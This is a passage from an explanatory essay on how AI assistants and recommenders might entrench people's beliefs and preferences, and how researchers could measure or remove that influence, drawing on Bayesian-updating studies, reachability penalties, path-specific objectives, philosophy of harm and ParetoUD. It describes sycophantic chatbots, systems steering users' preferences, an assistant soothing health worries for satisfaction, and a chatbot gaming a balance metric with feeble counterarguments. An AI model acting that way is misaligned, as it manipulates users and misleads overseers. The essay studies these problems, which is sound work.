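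Such a test can use fairly few people, because the counterargument can change opinions in minutes when the same change might otherwise take weeks. Suppose the counterargument moves non-users by 6 points and users by 2. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points and people's answers before and after correlate at 0.8, about 140 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. But a person's response to one argument in a survey may not predict how their opinion would drift over a year.

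*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) illustrates how to calculate the right response to known evidence. Participants estimated how likely an AI system was to be correct at a task and then saw whether it was. For a Bayesian, each result changes the belief by

(result − present belief) ÷ (n₀ + t)

where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, t counts the results so far, and n₀ measures how firmly the person held the initial belief. The researchers compared people's real changes with these calculated ones. A slope of 1 means that people moved as far as they should have, and a slope below 1 means that they moved too little.

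This slope can still miss entrenchment, because the calculation counts a smaller change as correct when a belief is firmly held. Suppose two people both think the system is right 60 per cent of the time, but n₀ is 4 for one and 49 for the other. After one wrong answer, the first should drop by 0.6 ÷ 5, or 12 points, and the second by 0.6 ÷ 50, or 1.2 points. If they do, both have a slope of 1. An assistant that had raised someone's n₀ from 4 to 49 would therefore have made their belief move a tenth as much without changing the slope. To detect entrenchment, researchers should compare n₀ itself between users and non-users. The study estimated it by asking participants what they would believe after a single correct or incorrect answer.

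An average can also combine people whose beliefs change a little with people whose beliefs don't change at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which analyses how people's reported beliefs respond to feedback when they work with AI, separates the two. Reported beliefs changed in only about a third of trials. A larger gap between feedback and belief made a change more likely, and the size of the change also tracked the gap. A study of entrenchment could record how many people don't change their answer after a counterargument, although some of them might have become slightly less confident.

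An ideal Bayesian is a poor substitute for the comparison group. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people given evidence of known strength overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. Compared with an ideal Bayesian, almost anyone could therefore look entrenched when given a strong counterargument, even if they had never used a chatbot.

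### Which opinions can someone still reach?

Relative reachability and attainable utility measure lost options, so they could in principle detect that someone is stuck even before the person would otherwise have changed. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a box blocking an agent's path. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side. Relative reachability penalizes the first option more because it makes more of the box's possible positions unreachable.

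The formula is

deviation = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

R is the reachability of s from the state named first. Gains in reachability count as zero. With a discount of 0.9 per step, R is 0.9 for a state one step away and 0.81 for a state two steps away.

To apply this to the woman who supports rent control, designers have to describe her state by both her opinion and how open she is to changing it. Suppose good arguments could once have moved her support by 20 points a month in either direction. After a year with the agreeable assistant, her support is still at 60, but good arguments would now take six months to lower it by 20 points. For simplicity, the table allows only four opinions.

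| Possible opinion | Reachability at the start | Reachability now | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

The average loss of openness is 0.22, although her opinion has not moved. Even a static baseline can detect this kind of entrenchment, because it compares her present openness with her earlier openness. But using this baseline would wrongly attribute the loss to the assistant if she would have become equally settled without it.

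Attainable utility measures how well goals can be achieved instead of which states can be reached. Krakovna and colleagues' version counts increases as well as decreases, so an assistant that made the woman more open to persuasion would also get a penalty. Designers could remove that penalty by counting only decreases, which is possible whether the measure uses states or goals.

Neither measure is ready to use on beliefs. Reachability depends on what the agent itself could achieve, so the measure would show no loss if a highly persuasive assistant could still change the woman's mind, even if her friends and newspapers no longer could. Designers would have to define reachability by what ordinary sources could achieve instead.

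They would also have to decide which opinions people should remain able to adopt. A student who learns why the Earth is round becomes harder to persuade that it is flat, and an unweighted average counts that as a loss. Krakovna and colleagues' general formula allows a different weight for each option, but someone has to choose the weights, and that choice would be controversial for political opinions.

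Reachability would be hard to measure in people. A program can work out every possible route through a grid world, but a person's openness to an opinion shows only when someone argues for it, and hearing the argument may change her. Researchers could give different counterarguments to randomly chosen groups and estimate their average openness, but a penalty would need an estimate for each user.

### Measuring what the system shows

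Researchers can measure the system's output instead of the person. For a chatbot, they can calculate the share of its arguments that support the user's view, which predicted people's choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. For a recommender, they can measure the variety of what it displays, for example with the entropy formula from the Spotify study. These measures don't require forecasting anyone's opinions, and developers can apply them to every conversation or list, even before releasing a product.

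But a system's output is only a possible cause of entrenchment. The man who quarrelled with his brother may ignore a chatbot that gives him only supporting arguments, or may become more set in his view after hearing a fair summary of both sides. In Song and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that argued both sides changed no more minds than one that always agreed. Conlon and Schwardmann's results better support using argument shares, but only for decisions people made within minutes.

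The right share of supporting arguments also depends on the evidence. If the evidence strongly favours the user's view, a chatbot would mislead them by presenting as many arguments against it as for it. Measured variety depends on which categories researchers count. For example, a measure of political balance would miss the loss of news on X.

A system trained on either measure could satisfy it without being any more helpful. For example, a chatbot could keep its arguments evenly balanced by following each strong argument for the user's view with a feeble one against it. Measures of output are therefore most useful alongside measures of people's opinions. A chatbot could also move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by using faulty or one-sided arguments, so Kroner Dale and colleagues recommend combining their own benchmark with tests of whether models represent diverse viewpoints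 fairly and whether they affect people's belief in true information.

### Removing the incentive to steer

Designers can also change what a system gains from influencing people, without measuring how much influence it has. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this to "delicate state", meaning anything that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a user's preferences. A path-specific objective rewards a system for the effects of its actions, except those it produces by changing the delicate state.

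In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects the 10 points. With a path-specific objective, designers calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

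With a path-specific objective, designers would calculate a recommender's reward from the tastes a user would have had under some default behaviour, much as in Carroll and colleagues' natural-shifts objective. Suppose a listener becomes easier to predict if he sticks to folk. An ordinary recommender trained for long-run clicks is rewarded for keeping him on folk. A path-specific objective removes that incentive, because his greater predictability adds nothing to the reward.

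The recommender may still keep him there unintentionally. If he accepts 8 in 10 folk songs today and 5 in 10 jazz songs, it will play folk because he is more likely to accept it, and he will never find out whether hearing more jazz would have led him to prefer it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system with no incentive to influence preferences may still affect them systematically as a side effect.

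One of the proposed defaults makes this more likely. When designers can't predict how a user's tastes would develop, they can calculate the reward as if those tastes stayed fixed. The recommender would then plan as if the listener will always like folk. Predicting changes in his tastes more accurately would help, but experiments alone can't establish the required effects over more than one step, so researchers also need a simulation or further assumptions.

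Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The method slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Preferences drifted even when recommendations were random. The researchers measured drift as distance from users' starting preferences. A recommender that froze those preferences would have scored best on this measure, so the experiment can't show whether the method prevents entrenchment.

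The method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that a system that isn't trying to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable, because most people can think critically when influences reach them from many directions. Narrowing weakens that argument because it leaves people with influences from fewer directions.

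## Is keeping someone from changing always a harm?

A retired teacher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that NASA faked the moon landings. He has joined a club whose members talk about little else, and without his AI assistant he would be at 70 per cent by the summer. But he takes each new claim to the assistant, which explains what is wrong with it, and he stays at 10. A young electrician starts at 70. She has taken up astronomy and without her assistant would be down to 10 by the summer, but the assistant has an answer to every doubt she mentions, and she stays at 70.

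| | Start | Summer | Summer, without the assistant | Deviation from the start | Deviation from the natural course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 10 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Electrician | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 60 |

Both assistants have entrenched a belief, and an impact penalty treats them the same whatever the baseline. But most people would welcome the teacher's assistant and object to the electrician's.

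Designers could record the direction of the gap as well as its size, but the direction depends on how they word the question. The teacher is 60 points below his natural course and the electrician is 60 points above hers, and these signs would swap if the designers asked for the chance that the landings were real. The designers would have to decide for each belief which direction is better, and that decision, rather than any measure of impact, would separate the two assistants.

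### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues make a more general version of this point with Bob, who ordinarily objects to conspiracy theories but welcomes them once he has been converted. They call this case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single way for the AI to behave is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could come to have. Most readers side with ordinary Bob, because the converted Bob looks like a product of manipulation. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe a different story in which the influence seems desirable.

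Suppose a man has withdrawn from his friends, and a system can send him a daily message urging him to call one of them. While withdrawn, he scores these messages at −100. A message makes him sociable, and he then scores them at +100. If the messages stop, he withdraws again. The states, actions and scores are the same as in Bob's case, where reward lock-in looked like a fault. Here it looks like good care, and many people would want the system to keep sending the messages.

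Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a case may not be enough to identify the right objective. The same limit applies to any score based only on that structure, including deviation from natural change, because the score must be the same for Bob and for the withdrawn man.

Designers could instead declare one state of mind correct and judge everything by it. They might choose the judgements a person would make without cognitive biases. Carroll and colleagues don't object to this if the chosen judgements lead to good behaviour, but they think such judgements are hard to find for complex settings. Even a good choice may not keep the person in the favoured state. Derek's wish to be a poet led his assistant to push him into a life he hated, and the same could happen with a wish the designers had picked for him.

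### Worse off than before, or worse off than otherwise

Philosophers disagree about whether people suffer harm when they are worse off than they were before (the temporal account) or when they are worse off than they would otherwise have been (the counterfactual account). This choice is much like the one between the two baselines.

Both accounts compare how well someone's life is going, which an impact penalty doesn't measure. Suppose that believing the moon landings were faked makes a person's life worse, because they lose friends over it or because being right matters in itself. On the counterfactual account, the electrician's assistant harms her and the teacher's assistant benefits him. On the temporal account, neither assistant does harm, because neither person ends up worse off than at the start.

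Critics of the temporal account often use cases with the same structure as entrenchment. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, describes a man with a cold who will get well today unless someone warms the room by a few degrees. Someone does, and he stays ill another day, although his cold gets no worse. Rabenberg thinks this clearly harms the man and rejects the temporal account for that reason.

Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends the account against a similar case, in which a doctor's drug delays a patient's recovery. Unruh replies that the patient still suffers harm under the account, being worse off than before the illness, and that the drug makes this harm more severe by prolonging it. The account isn't meant to settle whether the doctor has harmed the patient. This reply could apply to the electrician if her life went better before she took up the theory, but not to someone who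 grew up believing it. Unruh concedes a similar problem with a patient born with a painful condition, who has never been better off yet seems to suffer harm. On Unruh's hybrid account, people therefore suffer harm if they have lost well-being or if they are simply badly off.

The philosopher Judith Thomson offers another defence, which Rabenberg discusses. She argues that someone who can no longer improve has lost the chance of improving, and that this is a loss. The reachability measures similarly count lost options as a loss even when a person's opinion hasn't changed. Rabenberg objects that a good chance is worth having only for what it might bring. If that is right, losing the ability to adopt an opinion matters only when adopting it would have been good for the person, so simply counting lost opinions doesn't measure harm.

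### When something worse was coming anyway

The counterfactual account handles delayed recovery easily but has more trouble with preemption, where one harmful event takes the place of another. In Rabenberg's example, Jim breaks a man's arm, but if he hadn't, Joe would have torn it off at the same moment. The man is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, so the account implies that breaking his arm didn't harm him. It also implies that an assistant doesn't harm a woman by hardening her support for rent control if a campaigners' forum would otherwise have hardened it just as much. Immerman writes in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that the problem has led some philosophers to suggest abandoning the counterfactual account, and perhaps the notion of harm altogether.

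Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, replies that an event can be harmful in some respect without being harmful overall. In a case he takes from Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack is partly harmful, because it hurts and because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive Batman of the rest of his life. But it leaves him worse off overall only if it hurts more than the cannonball would have. Similarly, the assistant and the forum together keep the woman from reconsidering, although removing only one would change nothing. Researchers could detect this by comparing her with people who use neither.

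Hanna's distinction is not enough when the same agent would have done the worse thing. In another case, a man in anger management chokes someone he would otherwise have dismembered, and the counterfactual account implies that the choking benefits the victim overall. For free acts, Hanna therefore compares the victim's situation with one in which the man didn't try to hurt him at all, because choking and dismembering him would both have carried out the same basic intention. By that standard, a company that set out to keep its users by flattering them couldn't defend its chatbot by saying that it would otherwise have released a more flattering one.

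De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that Hanna's defence fails and that the counterfactual account is not neutral between theories of well-being, though its supporters claim it is. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes another repair, giving priority to the alternatives that bear directly on the question a situation raises for the person. This is close to choosing a baseline to fit the decision, and neither approach uses a single comparison for every purpose.

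### Preventing a change and failing to prompt one

Critics also say that the counterfactual account wrongly treats failing to benefit people as harming them. In an example Bradley discusses, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman's change of mind harms Robin, which Bradley finds implausible.

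Hanna accepts the implication if Batman really would have handed them over. In that case, the Joker slightly harms Robin by preventing a benefit, and because he does so through Batman's decision, that decision harms Robin too. But Hanna denies that failing to give someone a benefit is always a harm. If Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the most likely alternative may be that he never considers it, in which case Robin has lost nothing.

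Like the Joker, the electrician's assistant stopped a change that was on its way. An assistant that never mentioned the moon landings would also fail to help her, but it wouldn't hold her back. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot is harder to classify. It mostly failed to prompt the moderation that an ordinary chatbot produced, so it deprived people of something only if they would otherwise have used the ordinary one.

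Rabenberg proposes that preventing a benefit, even one already on its way, harms people only if it leaves them badly off in the respect concerned. Suppose a healthy man takes a pill that will turn him into a bodybuilder unless the room gets warmer, and someone warms it. He misses a larger gain in health than the man with the cold, but Rabenberg doesn't think his health has been harmed. By this rule, a streaming service that keeps a listener on folk music he enjoys does him no harm, even if he would have enjoyed jazz more. The rule fits the common feeling that some entrenchment is trivial, but it rests on intuitions about invented cases, and someone has to decide who counts as badly off.

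### Contentment with narrow options

Asking people whether they are content won't settle that question. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, uses the fox as a model for preferences that adjust to what is available without the person noticing. If preferences adapted without limit, people would be satisfied under any policy, so their satisfaction couldn't be used to choose between policies. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats sour grapes as one form of a wider phenomenon in which people feel better about their lives than their circumstances warrant.

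*Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Nussbaum's book chapter of the same title describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something that women have to put up with. She eventually left, came to hold firm views about her bodily integrity, and now helps other women report violence to the police. Her earlier acceptance did not prove that she had lost nothing. But part of the evidence for this is what she came to think later, and that evidence would not exist if something had kept her views from changing.

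A listener who is happy with folk has lost far less, and his situation also differs from the fox's. Jazz is available to him, but he has never come across it, so he has no frustrated wish to explain away. A satisfaction survey would still miss the loss in both cases.

However, adjusting to circumstances is not always a loss. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A runner who comes to love swimming after her knees give out has adapted to her options, but it would be odd to tell her she is deceiving herself. If a preference formed because someone's options were limited, that is a reason to look at it more closely, but not enough to condemn it.

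### Would the person endorse the process?

One way to tell harmful from harmless stability is to ask how people feel about a system's influence on them. Preferences about one's own preferences are called meta-preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it is holding her to her earlier wishes, but at her own request. The electrician never made such a request, and she might object if she knew that her assistant answered every doubt in the theory's favour.

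In Carroll and colleagues' model, people score what a system does, so they can express only indirectly whether and how they want to be influenced. The researchers suggest also letting people score changes from one state of mind to another. Alice could then give a low score to any change that left her indifferent to her health, no matter how content she would be afterwards.

But a system can also influence the endorsement. In a second version of the story, developers have trained Alice's assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and approves of how she got there, although she would have been horrified at the start. Designers will get opposite answers depending on whether they ask her before or after, and meta-preferences alone don't tell them which answer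 to trust.

### Does the view still respond to evidence?

Stability seems less worrying if the person would still change their mind for a good reason. Conspiracy theories are a useful test because many researchers have assumed that believers are largely immune to counterevidence. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. A chatbot argued against each person's theory, and the experiments varied one feature of the conversation at a time.

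The conversations still reduced belief when participants knew the chatbot was meant to persuade them, when its replies were half as long, and when a single tailored message replaced the dialogue. The effect weakened substantially only when the chatbot was told to persuade without facts or arguments. Costello and colleagues conclude that the conversations work mainly by supplying relevant counterevidence.

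This supports what the teacher's assistant does, which is to keep him at 10 by explaining what is wrong with each claim. But if believers respond to good evidence, the electrician probably would too, so her belief would pass the test even though she stays at 70 because the evidence doesn't reach her. The test is weak here because it covers only how she would respond to the evidence if she saw it. A better test would also include whether the assistant keeps a person in place by supplying evidence or by withholding it. That would separate the teacher from the electrician, but it wouldn't help with the folk listener, because no evidence could show that his taste is mistaken.

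### Would the change have been legitimate?

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* starts from the view that people's values can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways. It concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann's work on the same problem and say it is still an open question which changes are legitimate.

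A plausible standard is how far people direct the change themselves. The electrician was working her way out of the theory by studying the sky, while the teacher's change was coming from the people around him. By that standard, the electrician's assistant blocked a legitimate change and the teacher's assistant blocked a doubtful one. But the standard gives no clear answer for Alice, because she directed herself both when she asked the assistant to refuse and when she told it to stop refusing.

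Entrenchment creates a further difficulty, because legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, and here the change never happened. Take the man whose support for a car-free town centre would have fallen from 70 to 50 if he had heard more from the shopkeepers. They might have convinced him with their sales figures or worn him down by refusing to serve him, and a forecast of 50 is consistent with both. To apply the test, designers would need to predict why he would have changed his mind as well as by how much, and the methods for estimating natural change weren't built to do that.

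### Would every version of the person prefer the outcome?

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), avoids deciding which changes are legitimate. The system may act only in ways that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction, so no version can complain that the system made things worse. The rule still allows influence, which matters for tutors and therapy chatbots because much of their purpose is to change people. A mathematics tutor could pass if a student would be glad of the lessons both before and after coming to enjoy the subject.

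However, an objection from just one possible version of the person is enough to block the system. If the teacher could become a believer who would resent being talked out of the theory, his assistant is not allowed to correct the club's claims and has to let him drift to 70. The withdrawn man's messages fail for the same reason as Bob's conspiracy theories, because the two cases are mathematically the same. Doing nothing always passes the rule, however bad the natural course is.

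The rule also ignores states of mind that a person hopes for but couldn't reach. When doing nothing is the only option that satisfies the rule, Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers ask whether to build the system at all.

### Stability as a design goal

Designers who can't agree on any of these tests might aim to leave people's preferences as they are. Carroll and colleagues note that Dean and Morgenstern (2022) suggested stationary preferences as a goal for recommender systems.

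This goal has several advantages. Designers can compare a person's answers now with their answers at the start, which is much easier than forecasting the person's life without the system. The goal also limits the power of companies, because a platform makes fewer decisions about which tastes are better if it tries to leave its users' tastes alone than if it tries to improve them. It guards against the kind of influence that drove simulated users towards tastes they would once have disliked. People also have their own reasons to want some stability, since friendships, promises and long projects depend on caring next year about roughly what they care about now.

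These arguments are strongest where people would have stayed much the same anyway, or where the main danger is a system that pushes them. They are weaker when someone is already changing, because keeping that person's preferences stationary then requires steering them, which the goal of stationary preferences was meant to prevent. The assistant's influence on the teacher can be justified by the quality of its answers and the fact that he asked for them, but the only justification for the influence on the electrician is that she still believes what she believed before.

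Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best behaviour will work for people whose preferences change. But they are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without one. A good friend would probably have argued with the teacher about the moon landings and asked the electrician what she had seen through the telescope.
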